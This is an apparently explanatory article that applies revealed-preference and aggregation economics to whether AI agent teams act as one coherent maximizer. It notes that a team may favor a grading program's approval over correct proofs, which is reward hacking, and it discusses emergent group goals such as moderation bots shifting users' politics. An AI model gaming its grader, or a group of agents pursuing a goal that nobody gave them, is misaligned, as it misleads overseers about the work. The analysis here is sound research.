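# When do collections of AI agents behave like one coherent maximizer?

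## What it means for a group to act as one maximizer

A system is a coherent maximizer if its choices can all be described as picking the available option that ranks highest on a single fixed utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Economists routinely describe a consumer or a firm this way. Researchers in AI safety ask whether the description also fits a collection of AI systems, such as a team of agents (AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) or many copies of one model. If it does, anyone who knows what the collection ranks highest can roughly predict what it will do in a new situation without following each of its parts.

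In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 copies of a model from the AI company Anthropic wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Each copy worked on its own virtual machine without internet access. One lead copy was told to split the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers. They coordinated through a shared code repository and database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. The team had 60 statements to prove and finished in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) had presented the first complete Lean proof two months earlier. That proof had 13 million lines, and the team's was a seventh as long.

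An observer could predict this team's behavior by treating it as a single agent that wants the theorem proved, and expect effort to go to whichever statement is holding up the rest. The observer could also work out what each copy will do from its instructions and the notes it has read, then add up the results. The single-agent prediction takes far less work, and for this run it gets the outcome right. It would have failed for the early attempts at the earlier proof. Those agents all had the same theorem to prove, but they lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively until researchers moved them to a platform that showed which unproved pieces were ready to work on.

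### Kinds of AI collection

The Fermat team was a multi-instance deployment, meaning many copies of one model ran at once, each with its own context (the text the copy has received and written so far). It was also an orchestrated team, because its lead was an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a task among other agents and combines their results. And it was a swarm, the usual word for many agents that work at once and can affect one another through messages or shared files. In an ensemble, a program asks several models the same question, or asks one model several times, and combines the outputs into one answer, for instance by majority vote. The models in an ensemble don't need to exchange messages or share files.

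Identical agents can perform very differently depending on how they are organized. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 23 hard problems from a mathematics benchmark. Independent agents solved 35% of them and a team of four solved 57%. An organization that worked in phases, exploring alternative lines of reasoning and having a team check each promising answer, solved 78%. The three arrangements differed in ability, but they may all have had the same goal of finding the correct answers.

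Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when each can treat the others as tools, sending a prompt and getting a response. They have more trouble when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This suggests that an orchestrated team is more likely to fit the single-agent description than a group of equals, though smooth cooperation is a much weaker property than maximizing one function.

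### Choosing consistently from a budget

Economists have a test for maximizers that uses only their choices. Suppose an AI agent has 10 credits a day to spend on hours of computing and hours of expert review. On Monday an hour of computing costs 1 credit and an hour of review costs 2. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the agent spends all 10 credits on 4 hours of computing and 2 of review.

Suppose the agent had bought 8 hours of computing and 1 hour of review on Monday. Its two choices would then be consistent with a single ranking. Tuesday's bundle would have cost only 8 credits on Monday, so the agent could have bought it but chose a bundle it ranks higher. By Tuesday the higher-ranked bundle cost 17 credits, which was more than the agent could afford, so it bought the other one.

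Suppose the agent had instead bought 2 hours of computing and 4 of review on Monday. On each day, the other day's bundle would have cost 8 credits, and the agent passed it over. If more is better, a utility function would have to rank each bundle above the other, which no function can do.

The second pair of purchases violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, or weak axiom for short, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938: whoever picks A when B was affordable never picks B when A is affordable. For the first pair it is easy to write down a utility function that explains both days. With $c$ hours of computing and $r$ hours of review, one that works is

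$$U(c,r)=\min\{\,c+2r-8,\;\; 2c+r-10\,\}.$$

The first term is the bundle's Monday cost minus 8, so no bundle the agent could afford on Monday scores above 2, and the one it bought that day scores 2. The second term is the bundle's Tuesday cost minus 10, so no bundle the agent could afford on Tuesday scores above 0, and the one it bought that day scores 0.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

With three or more goods, an agent can pass the weak axiom on every pair of choices and still have no utility function. For example, an agent might have 8 credits a day to spend on computing, review and storage. Bundle A is 2 units each of computing and storage, B is 2 each of computing and review, and C is 2 each of review and storage.

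| Day | Prices of computing, review, storage | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 6 | 10 | A |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 | B |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 10 | 8 | C |

The agent picked A when it could afford B, but it could not afford A when it picked B. The same holds for B and C, and for C and A, so no pair of choices violates the weak axiom. Yet the three choices together would require $U(A)>U(B)>U(C)>U(A)$, which no utility function can satisfy.

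The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out cycles of every length. It forbids any chain of choices in which the agent bought each bundle when the next one cost no more, and bought the last when the first cost strictly less. Any utility maximizer that prefers more to less satisfies GARP. Afriat's theorem of 1967 shows the converse. If a finite list of choices satisfies GARP, a continuous, strictly increasing utility function with diminishing returns explains every choice on the list. Utility maximization therefore implies nothing about such data beyond GARP. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states and proves the theorem.

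The proof also gives a recipe. Write $x_t$ for the bundle that the agent bought at time $t$ and $p_t$ for the prices. Then look for a utility level $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ (the worth of one extra credit at that time) such that, for every two times $s$ and $t$,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t).$$

A computer can quickly solve these inequalities or show that they have no solution. If they have one, the minimum of $u_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x-x_t)$ over all times $t$ is a utility function for the data. The formula for $U(c,r)$ above came from this method. For the inconsistent pair of purchases, the inequalities require each bundle's utility to be lower than the other's, so they have no solution.

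Economists devised all this for one buyer with an explicit budget. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that researchers adapt it to language models by treating the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews the results for single models. A common score is the critical cost efficiency index. To compute it, a researcher shrinks all budgets by the same factor until the inconsistencies disappear, and that factor is the score. The inconsistent pair above gets 0.8, because each rejected bundle cost 8 of the 10 credits. GPT-3.5, now an old model, averaged more than 0.997 in each of four kinds of budget task, better than human subjects in comparable experiments.

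The test behind this high score was fairly easy, because the tasks had only two goods, and with two goods any inconsistency shows up in some pair of choices. Consistency also depends on how the model is prompted. In another experiment that Andrews cites, giving models personas such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made their choices substantially less consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models are coherent about the economic content of a choice but do less well at ignoring features that should not matter. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite evidence that language models behave like textbook maximizers, but also work that disputes whether they have stable preferences. Andrews suggests testing a model within one role at a time, since it is unclear that answers given in different roles ought to agree. This advice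 does not cover a team whose members are copies of one model in different roles.

### Why "it maximizes something" is an empty claim

The test can rule out some agents only because it requires the utility function to rise when the agent gets more. Without that requirement, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, every possible set of choices fits a constant utility function, which gives all bundles the same number. Even the inconsistent agent maximizes that function, since whatever it buys ties for first place. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, make the same observation about AI agents: treating something as the maximizer of a constant yields no false predictions, but no informative ones either. A function that gives 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else is hardly better, because it fits every past choice but doesn't help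 predict the next one.

So the claim that an AI team is a maximizer is meaningful only if its proponent specifies in advance what counts as more (finished proofs, say) and which choices would refute the claim. The choices must also give the team a chance to fail. For example, if the earlier agent with 10 credits buys 6 hours of computing and 2 of review on Monday, then 2 of computing and 6 of review on Tuesday, it passes. But these purchases are no evidence that it is a maximizer, because on each day the other day's bundle would have cost 14 credits.

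Even a demanding test does not fully settle what the system is maximizing, because many utility functions fit the same finite list of choices. For example, one successful run of the Fermat team is equally consistent with an agent that ranks correct proofs highest and with one that ranks the grading program's approval highest. These two agents would behave differently only if the grader had a flaw, but the difference could then be large.

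### Where the question comes from

In AI safety, the question grew out of a worry that a group of systems could have goals that nobody gave to any one of them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues discuss this as "emergent agency" in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they attribute a goal to a group only when doing so helps predict what the group does. Their main example is a termite colony. Assuming that the colony has the goal of building a mound predicts its behavior well, but assuming that a single termite has this goal does little to predict what that termite does. For AI, they imagine a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot tries only to raise engagement or filter out unwanted content, but together they shift users' political views. Hammond and colleagues call the discussion speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no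 example among advanced AI agents.

In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that a system of many AI services is not equivalent to one utility-maximizing agent. Much of his case rests on bounded tasks. If a component's objective covers only its own task and penalizes resource use and side effects, then remote and long-term effects add nothing to its score, and optimizing it harder does not push it towards them. The moderation bots are a hard case for this view because each has a narrow task, yet the group has a broad effect. That effect alone does not show that the group has a goal, but it would be reasonable to say it had one if the bots found a new route to the same political result after the network changed.

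Economists met this problem much earlier with the representative agent, a single imagined maximizer whose choices equal the combined choices of a group. Models of a whole economy often use one such consumer to represent millions. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, criticized the practice as unjustified and usually misleading. Three of his objections separate questions that people tend to confuse when they call a group "one agent".

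### Three separate questions

A group's choices can be inconsistent even when each member's choices are consistent. Kirman points out that a group may choose x when y is available and later choose y when x is available, although none of its members would ever do so. A theorem of Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu shows how few properties of individual demand carry over to the group's total demand.

*Does the same utility function still predict the group after its resources, tasks or members change?* A function that fits past choices perfectly may still fail this test. Kirman's example is a study of a change in margin requirements, which limit how far investors can buy shares with borrowed money. The change affected only some investors. Economists could construct one representative investor for the market before the change and another for the market after it, but the two had different preferences,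 so the first gave misleading forecasts of the change's effects. To test the Fermat team this way, one could halve its computing allowance, assign it a different theorem, or replace half of its helpers with another company's model, then check whether the old utility function still predicts what the team does.

A group's choices can fit a single utility function that doesn't match what its members want. Kirman reports that a representative agent can prefer situation a to situation b while every person it represents prefers b to a. Such an agent describes the group's choices correctly but misjudges which situation is better for its members. With AI agents, it is less clear whether to count the preferences each agent shows when it chooses alone or those of the people it works for. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) examined the people's preferences, using simulated users who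 had to share something, such as a compute budget or the money for a group food order. In all four of its environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. In either arrangement, consistent choices would not show that the users got what they wanted, since a group food order could follow the same ranking every day and still be a meal that none of them wanted.

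## Why trade among consistent agents can give an inconsistent total

Two agents and two goods are enough to produce an inconsistent total. Suppose two AI agents each have 6 credits a day to spend on computing and expert review, both sold by the hour. The review-first agent buys up to 3 hours of review and spends the rest of its credits on computing. The computing-first agent buys up to 3 hours of computing and spends the rest on review. On Monday computing costs 1 credit an hour and review costs 2, and on Tuesday the prices swap.

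| Hours of (computing, review) | Monday, prices (1, 2) | Tuesday, prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Review-first agent | (0, 3) | (1.5, 3) |
| Computing-first agent | (3, 1.5) | (3, 0) |
| Total | (3, 4.5) | (4.5, 3) |
| Cost of the total that day | 12 | 12 |
| Cost of the same total on the other day | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Each agent satisfies the weak axiom. On Tuesday the review-first agent could have had its Monday bundle for 3 credits, so it ranks its Tuesday bundle higher. It didn't buy that bundle on Monday because it would have cost 7.5 credits. The computing-first agent is the mirror image: it ranks its Monday bundle higher, and on Tuesday that bundle would have cost 7.5. With $c$ hours of computing and $r$ hours of review, these utility functions explain all four purchases:

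$$U_{\text{review-first}}=c+3\min\{r,3\},\qquad U_{\text{computing-first}}=r+3\min\{c,3\}.$$

The pair's total purchases violate the weak axiom. On Monday the pair spent 12 credits on (3, 4.5) when (4.5, 3) would have cost 10.5, and on Tuesday it spent 12 credits on (4.5, 3) when (3, 4.5) would have cost 10.5. The pair scores 0.875 on the critical cost efficiency index, although each member alone scores a perfect 1. The pair also bought more computing on the day when computing cost twice as much.

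### How a price change moves purchasing power

On Tuesday the review-first agent's old bundle costs 3 credits instead of 6, so the agent spends the 3 credits left over on 1.5 hours of computing. The computing-first agent's old bundle now costs 7.5 credits, which is 1.5 more than the agent has, so it gives up its 1.5 hours of review. These two adjustments account for the entire change in the total.

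To check this, suppose that on Tuesday the operator takes 3 credits from the review-first agent and gives 1.5 to the computing-first agent. Each agent then has exactly enough credits for its Monday bundle and buys it again. The total stays at (3, 4.5), so there is no inconsistency.

A single buyer with 12 credits would have gained 1.5 credits from the same price change and spent them according to one ranking. In the pair, one member gains 3 credits and the other loses 1.5, and the member that gains spends the extra credits on the good that has just become expensive.

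Economists write this as a sum of two effects. If the price of good $k$ rises slightly, agent $i$'s demand for good $j$ changes by

$$\frac{\partial x_{ij}}{\partial p_k}=s_{ijk}-x_{ik}\,\frac{\partial x_{ij}}{\partial m_i},$$

where $m_i$ is the agent's budget. The first term is the substitution effect, the change that would remain if someone adjusted the budget so that the agent could just afford its old bundle. The second is the income effect: the agent loses purchasing power in proportion to how much of good $k$ it buys, and cuts back on whatever it would have bought with its last credit. Substitution effects cause no trouble when added up. If every member's budget moved so that it could just afford its old bundle, the total would satisfy the weak axiom too. Income effects add up to those of a single buyer only in special cases, such as Gorman's, where all members would spend an extra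 credit in the same way.

### Three prices that clear one market

The two budgets can also come from trade. Suppose each agent starts each day with an endowment of 2 hours of computing and 2 of review, and can sell any of this at the going prices. The endowment is worth 6 credits on both days, so the purchases are the same as before. On Monday the pair wants (3, 4.5) but has (4, 4). Its excess demand, what it wants minus what it has, is (−1, 0.5).

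With the price of computing fixed at 1, the pair's excess demand for review is $1-1/q$ when the price of review, $q$, is between one half and 2. The market clears at $q=1$, where excess demand is zero. If $q$ is slightly above 1, the agents demand more review than is available, and a market-maker that raises the price of whatever is scarce will push $q$ further up. The rise ends at $q=3$, where the review-first agent is indifferent between spending a credit on computing and spending it on its first hours of review, and the market can clear again. If $q$ starts slightly below 1, it falls to $1/3$ in the same way.

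So the same two agents with the same resources have three market-clearing prices, and which one they reach depends on the starting price. The computing-first agent does best at $q=3$ and the review-first agent at $q=1/3$.

The pair holds (4, 4) when review costs 1 and when it costs 3, but wants (3, 4.5) when it costs 2. A single consistent buyer could not behave this way. Any bundle it could afford at a price of 2 would also be affordable at 1 or at 3, so if it was content to hold (4, 4) at both of those prices, it would be content to hold (4, 4) at 2 as well.

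A market with several equilibria may still respond predictably to small changes. In 1970 Gérard Debreu proved that, under smoothness conditions, almost every economy has equilibria that are separate from one another and move continuously when endowments change slightly. He recalled this work in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode* (Debreu, 1983). A market at a stable equilibrium might therefore settle at a nearby one after a small shock. Kirman mentions this defense of standard practice but considers it full of pitfalls.

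### The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem

The two-agent example might look like a curiosity that a few sensible assumptions would remove. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein asked, in effect, how much of each agent's consistency survives when many agents' trades add up to a total. Write $z_i(p)$ for agent $i$'s excess demand at the price list $p$, and $Z(p)$ for the sum over all agents. Under standard assumptions, three properties of the individual functions carry over to the sum:

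- **Continuity.** A small change in prices causes only a small change in excess demand.
- **Walras' law.** $p\cdot Z(p)=0$, which means that the goods the group wants to buy are worth exactly as much as the goods it wants to sell.
- **Dependence on relative prices only.** $Z(\lambda p)=Z(p)$ for every positive number $\lambda$, so doubling all prices changes nothing.

An individual agent's excess demand also satisfies the weak axiom. Sonnenschein conjectured that the sum of the agents' excess demands has to satisfy only the three properties. As Debreu recounts, Rolf Mantel proved this for smooth functions in 1974, and Debreu proved the general case the same year.

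The theorem states that for $n$ goods, any function $f$ with the three properties, and any positive number $\varepsilon$, however small, there are $n$ agents whose total excess demand equals $f(p)$ at all prices above $\varepsilon$, with prices measured on a fixed scale. Each agent has a positive endowment and textbook preferences, meaning that it prefers more to less and prefers a mixture of two equally good bundles to either of them. Chiappori and Ekeland, in *Individual Excess Demands*, give a short proof for smooth functions with $n$ or more agents. They add that all $n$ are needed only where total excess demand is zero, and that $n-1$ are enough elsewhere.

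In Debreu's words, utility maximization puts "essentially no restriction" on total excess demand. The function $f$ can violate the weak axiom any number of times. It can have many market-clearing prices, or none that a market-maker would reach by raising the price of scarce goods and lowering the price of plentiful ones. With three or more goods, that procedure can make prices cycle forever.

### Why the construction works

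The argument below shows why the theorem holds, using little mathematical machinery. It follows Debreu's way of splitting up the target function, as Hens outlines it in *An Extension of Mantel (1976) to Incomplete Markets* (2001).

Since only relative prices matter, scale every price list so that $p\cdot p=1$. Create one agent for each good. Agent $i$ always wants more of good $i$ and pays for it with a mixed basket containing each good in proportion to its price. With $e_i$ standing for one unit of good $i$, its excess demand is

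$$z_i(p)=\beta_i(p)\,\bigl(e_i-p_i\,p\bigr).$$

The trade balances because $p\cdot(e_i-p_i p)=p_i-p_i=0$. The positive number $\beta_i(p)$ sets the size of the trade and can be any continuous function of prices.

This agent is consistent whatever $\beta_i$ is. Suppose at prices $p$ it could have afforded the trade it makes at some other prices $p'$. Then $p\cdot z_i(p')\le 0$, which simplifies to $p_i\le p'_i\,(p\cdot p')$. Two different price vectors of length one have $p\cdot p'<1$, so good $i$ was strictly cheaper at $p$ than at $p'$. The price of good $i$ therefore rises at every step in any chain of revealed preferences, so the chain can never return to its starting point and the agent satisfies GARP.

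What remains is to choose the sizes so that the trades add up to $f$. The entries of $f(p)$ may be negative, so add a large multiple $\lambda$ of the price list to make them all positive, and let $\beta_i(p)$ be the $i$-th entry of $f(p)+\lambda p$. The total is then

$$\sum_i z_i(p)=f(p)+\lambda p-\bigl(p\cdot f(p)+\lambda\bigr)p=f(p),$$

where the last step uses Walras' law. The lower limit on prices ensures that one finite $\lambda$ is large enough everywhere and that finite endowments can cover everything the agents sell. The full proof also has to find well-behaved preferences that produce these trades at all the prices at once.

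The construction depends on the freedom to choose $\beta_i$, which Chiappori and Ekeland show is general. How well off an agent is at each price list determines the direction of its trade but not the size. If each agent has a fixed budget in credits instead of an endowment to sell, the budget also determines the size, and the problem becomes much harder. They solved this version in 1999, but only for very smooth functions and only near a given price list.

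### Mantel's version with homothetic preferences

The agents in the two-agent example change the mix of what they buy as they get richer. Mantel showed in 1976 that the total can be inconsistent even when agents have homothetic preferences, under which an agent with twice the budget buys twice as much of everything at the same prices. Hens states the result for any smooth target function that obeys Walras' law, on a closed and bounded range of prices, and any $n$ endowments, none of which is a combination of the others. If one multiplies all the endowments by a large enough number $k$, there are $n$ agents with homothetic preferences and these scaled endowments whose excess demands add up to the target.

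Mantel splits what each agent buys per credit into two parts. The larger part is a well-behaved demand, and the smaller part is the target function divided by $k$. Across all agents, the larger parts add up to the total endowment at every price, so they cancel out of excess demand. Budgets grow in proportion to $k$, which undoes the division, so the smaller parts add up to exactly the target. A large $k$ makes the smaller part small enough that each agent's demand stays consistent.

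The total holdings of such a group are therefore a large constant plus a small irregular part. A test on these holdings could give an efficiency score close to 1, as if the group were nearly a single buyer. But prices respond to excess demand, which does not include the constant, so the market could still have many equilibria or never settle.

Gjerstad (1996), in *Multiple Equilibria in Exchange Economies with Homothetic, Nearly Identical Preferences*, notes that the endowments in Mantel's theorem can be arbitrarily close to proportional, meaning that every agent holds nearly the same mix of goods. If they are exactly proportional, a theorem of Eisenberg implies that the group does act as one buyer.

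### Copies of one model with unequal budgets

The total can be inconsistent even when all the agents have the same preferences, as copies of one AI model might. Kirman and Koch (1986) proved this in *Market Excess Demand in Exchange Economies with Identical Preferences and Collinear Endowments*. For any $n$ different positive shares that add up to 1, and any target function with the three properties, there are $n$ agents with the same preferences, each holding its share of every good, whose total excess demand matches the target at all prices above a chosen minimum. The shares can be as close to equal as one likes, as long as no two are the same.

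A small example shows how identical agents can produce an inconsistent total. Two copies of a model both buy 3 hours of review first, then up to 6 hours of computing, and then more review. One utility function that gives this behavior at the prices below is

$$U(c,r)=3\min\{c,6\}+8\min\{r,3\}+r.$$

The small copy owns 2 hours of each good and the large copy owns 5 hours of each. The small copy's budget is 6 credits and the large copy's is 15 at both Monday's and Tuesday's prices.

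| Hours of (computing, review) | Monday, prices (1, 2) | Tuesday, prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Small copy, 6 credits | (0, 3) | (1.5, 3) |
| Large copy, 15 credits | (6, 4.5) | (6, 3) |
| Total | (6, 7.5) | (7.5, 6) |
| One copy with all 21 credits | (6, 7.5) | (6, 9) |

Each total cost 21 credits on the day the copies bought it and would have cost 19.5 on the other day, so the two totals violate the weak axiom. The copies share a ranking but are at different points on it, so they respond differently to price changes. When review becomes cheap, the small copy spends its gain on computing. The large copy already has all the computing it wants, and when computing becomes expensive, it cuts back on review.

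The last row of the table illustrates a remark by Kirman. Even when all agents share a ranking, a single agent with that ranking and all their resources will generally choose differently from the group, unless preferences are homothetic. In the table, the two choices differ on Tuesday.

If the copies' preferences are identical and homothetic, the group acts as one buyer even when budgets are unequal. But this can fail when preferences are only nearly identical. Gjerstad studied two agents who each own one of two goods and have homothetic preferences. He measured the distance between their preferences by the percentage difference in their purchases when they face the same budget. However small he made this distance, he could find a pair of agents with at least three market-clearing prices. In his examples, the closer the two agents' preferences are, the less willing they must be to substitute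 one good for the other. The case is therefore most relevant when agents need the goods in almost fixed proportions, such as processors and memory.

These results also apply to deployments of many copies of one model. Suppose an operator gives the copies different allowances of computing, storage and human review, and lets them trade at posted prices. Their total purchases may not maximize any utility function, even if every copy perfectly maximizes the same one. The problem disappears if the allowances are equal, because every copy then buys the same bundle and the total is a multiple of it.

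The theorems assume that each agent takes prices as given and cares only about what it holds itself. They therefore don't apply to the Fermat team, whose copies had no prices to respond to. If those copies shared a preference, it was presumably about the team's proof and not about how many machines each of them controlled. Two copies can be said to have "the same goal" when both want the same proof finished, or when each wants as much computing as possible for its own work, but these situations are very different. Kirman makes a related objection that the economic models let agents interact only through prices, while real agents also bargain, pass on information, build reputations and form groups.

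### What data can still refute

Kirman reports an objection by Yves Balasko to the theorem's lower limit on prices. Balasko argues that as the price of a good approaches zero, agents who always want more of it will ask for very large amounts. A function that behaves otherwise near zero cannot be any economy's excess demand, so the set of possible functions is much smaller than the theorem suggests. Kirman replies that this doesn't materially affect his point. He seems right about the weak axiom, since the prices in both examples above are far from zero.

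A more important reply starts from the observation that nobody sees an excess demand function. Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues (2002) point out in *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory* that in principle one can observe excess demand only when the market clears, and it is then zero by definition. Observers do see prices change as endowments change. Brown and Matzkin (1996) showed in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold* that such data can refute the hypothesis that every member is a maximizer, even if nobody records what each member bought.

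Two days of data can be enough to show that an agent violated the weak axiom, even if an observer sees none of its purchases. Suppose the agent spends its whole budget each day. On Monday, an hour of computing costs 1 credit and an hour of review costs 2. The whole market contains 2 hours of computing and 10 of review, and the agent starts with 5 hours of review, worth 10 credits. It can end the day with at most 2 hours of computing, so it must hold between 4 and 5 hours of review. On Tuesday, computing costs 2 credits and review costs 1. The market contains 10 hours of computing and 2 of review, and the agent starts with 5 hours of computing, again worth 10 credits. It must end the day with between 4 and 5 hours of computing and at most 2 of review. Whatever it held at the end of either day would have cost at most 8 credits at the other day's prices. On each day it could therefore have bought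 the other day's bundle for less than it spent, which violates the weak axiom.

For the general case, Brown and Matzkin combined Afriat's inequalities for every agent with the budget constraints and the requirement that purchases add up to the available total. A theorem from logic guarantees that a computer can eliminate the unobserved quantities (utility levels, the worth of an extra credit and individual purchases), leaving conditions only on prices, incomes and total resources. Brown (1997), in *Three Lectures on the Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies*, explains that this elimination can take impractically long. However, he and Matzkin derived usable conditions for pairs of observations, called the weak axiom of revealed equilibrium. With three or more observations, every pair can satisfy these conditions even when consistent agents could not have produced the full data set by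 trading.

This result rebuts the objection that a theory of maximizing agents is compatible with everything. It does not show that such agents add up to one maximizer, and Brown says explicitly that he and Matzkin were not testing that. The pair of agents at the start of this section would pass Brown and Matzkin's test because both agents are maximizers, yet the pair's total violates the weak axiom.

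Data that would refute maximization by the agents may also be hard to find. Balasko and Tvede (2005), in *Equilibrium data sets and compatible utility rankings*, proved that if total resources stay the same, or grow in the same proportion for every good, then any finite list of prices and incomes fits some set of maximizing agents. This also holds if growth is close enough to proportional. The refutation above worked because the totals swung from (2, 10) to (10, 2).

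Knowing who owns what also matters. Chiappori and colleagues showed that an observer who sees how prices respond to each agent's endowment can usually work out each agent's demand function, although homothetic preferences are an exception. If the observer sees only total endowments and there are at least as many agents as goods, the restrictions vanish, at least for small changes around a given point. The operator of a market among AI agents would normally have a record of each agent's allowance, so they would be better placed than an economist who has only national totals.

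### "Anything can happen" does not mean that it usually does

The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem states that for every function with the three properties, some group of agents produces it. It does not show how common such groups are. The agents in Debreu's proof are peculiar. Kirman notes that each of them is a net buyer of one particular good no matter how expensive that good becomes. Debreu reported that the theorem redirected research towards the distribution of agents' characteristics, and later work found distributions of income or preferences that make total demand well behaved.

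The inconsistency in this section's first example depends on such details. It arose because each agent, after buying 3 hours of its favorite good, spent everything it had left on the other one. If each agent instead spends half of the remainder on each good, the totals become (4.5, 3.75) on Monday and (3.75, 4.5) on Tuesday. Tuesday's total would have cost 12.75 credits on Monday, which is more than the pair had, so the pair's choices are now consistent. For these budgets and prices, the inconsistency appears only if both agents spend more than two thirds of the remainder on the good they care less about.

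## When a market acts like a single buyer, and whether its preferences match its members'

The totals in the previous section were inconsistent because each agent spent its last credits on the good it otherwise cared less about. Under some other spending habits, a representative agent exists. The conditions that guarantee one differ in how much an operator can rearrange the group before the representative no longer fits it.

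### When it doesn't matter who holds the money

The most demanding condition is that the group's total purchases depend only on prices and its total budget. An operator could then move credits from one agent to another without changing what the group buys in total. The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1953 that this holds if and only if each consumer's purchases rise with income along a straight line and all consumers' lines have the same slope (as summarized by Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues, 2015).

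This is because moving one credit from one agent to another leaves total purchases unchanged only if the recipient buys exactly what the donor gives up. For this to hold whatever the two agents own, every agent must spend an extra credit on the same things at every budget.

Gorman's condition is usually expressed through indirect utility, the highest utility an agent can reach with a budget of $m_i$ at prices $p$. It must have the form

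$$v_i(p,m_i)=a_i(p)+b(p)\,m_i,$$

where $a_i$ can differ between agents but $b$ is the same for all. A standard formula, Roy's identity, then gives agent $i$'s purchases of good $j$:

$$x_{ij}=-\frac{1}{b}\left(\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial p_j}+m_i\,\frac{\partial b}{\partial p_j}\right).$$

Adding this up over all agents leaves only the sum of the budgets, so the division of the money drops out.

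For example, suppose one agent needs 2 hours of expert review before it can do anything useful, and another needs 4 hours of computing. After meeting these needs, each agent splits its remaining credits equally between the two goods. If both goods cost 1 credit an hour and each agent has 10 credits, the first buys 4 hours of computing and 6 of review, and the second buys 7 and 3. Together they buy 11 hours of computing and 9 of review. If the operator moves 4 credits from the first agent to the second, the first buys 2 hours of computing and 4 of review, and the second buys 9 and 5, so the totals stay the same.

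The example fails if the operator leaves an agent with too little credit to meet its basic need. Few preferences satisfy the condition for all budgets. According to Jackson and Yariv's *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (2018), Gorman's 1961 paper essentially leaves two cases. Either all agents have identical homothetic preferences, or their preferences are quasi-linear, which means they all spend any extra credit on the same good.

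When Gorman's condition holds, the representative's preferences are also a fairly reliable guide to what is good for the members. A theorem in Maffezzoli's *Aggregation* (2015) covers an economy with production in which every household buys some of every good. It states that any feasible allocation that maximizes the representative's utility is Pareto optimal, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing.

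### Different tastes and fixed budget shares

A representative can exist for members with very different tastes if each member's share of the total budget stays fixed. Eisenberg (1958), in *Aggregation of Utility Functions*, proved this for agents with homothetic preferences. Write $\beta_i$ for agent $i$'s share of the total budget, and choose its utility function $u_i$ so that doubling a bundle doubles its utility. The group's total purchases are then always those of a single agent that ranks total bundles $x$ by

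$$U(x)=\max\Bigl\{\sum_i \beta_i\log u_i(x_i)\;:\;\sum_i x_i=x\Bigr\}.$$

The representative therefore values a total bundle as if it were divided among the members to maximize the share-weighted sum of their log utilities.

A short argument shows why nobody actually has to do the dividing. Imagine a planner who controls the whole budget $M$ and wants to maximize this sum. Let $E_i(p)$ be what one unit of utility costs agent $i$ at prices $p$. An agent with $m_i$ credits can reach a utility of $m_i/E_i(p)$, so the planner's sum is

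$$\sum_i\beta_i\log m_i-\sum_i\beta_i\log E_i(p).$$

The planner can influence only the first part, which is largest when $m_i=\beta_i M$. Each agent already has this budget and spends it in the way that is best for itself, so the planner would buy the same total as the agents buy on their own.

Eisenberg also proved that if such a group divides a given supply through a market, each agent's utility is the same at every equilibrium, even if several sets of prices clear the market. By contrast, the two agents in the previous section had three market-clearing prices, and each agent's welfare depended on which one they reached.

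Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, put the result in a form that is much easier to compute with. The representative's own cost of a unit of utility, $E(p)$, satisfies

$$\log E(p)=\sum_i\beta_i\log E_i(p)$$

up to a constant that doesn't affect choices. To find the representative, one only has to take a weighted average.

Suppose one agent spends 80% of its budget on computing and 20% on review at any prices, and another does the reverse. Economists call such preferences Cobb-Douglas. The agents' unit costs are proportional to $p_c^{0.8}p_r^{0.2}$ and $p_c^{0.2}p_r^{0.8}$, where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the prices of computing and review. If the first agent has three quarters of the credits, the geometric average of these costs, weighted by credits, is proportional to $p_c^{0.65}p_r^{0.35}$. The group then spends 65% of its credits on computing,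 as a single agent with the utility function $c^{0.65}r^{0.35}$ would. If the second agent has three quarters instead, the group spends 35% on computing.

Each of these representatives is consistent, but they are different agents, so a group that switches from one to the other can violate the weak axiom. Suppose the pair has a combined 100 credits on each of two days.

| | Prices of (computing, review) | Budgets of the two agents | Total hours | Cost of this total on the other day |
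|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.25, 1) | 75 and 25 | (52, 35) | 95.75 |
| Tuesday | (1, 1.25) | 25 and 75 | (35, 52) | 95.75 |

On each day the pair could have bought the other day's total and had more than 4 credits left over. The division of the money changed between the two days, but nobody's preferences did. In a market where agents earn their budgets by selling what they own, price changes alone can shift each agent's share of the money, so Mantel's theorem in the previous section does not contradict Eisenberg's, although both concern homothetic preferences.

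### How much the total reveals about the members

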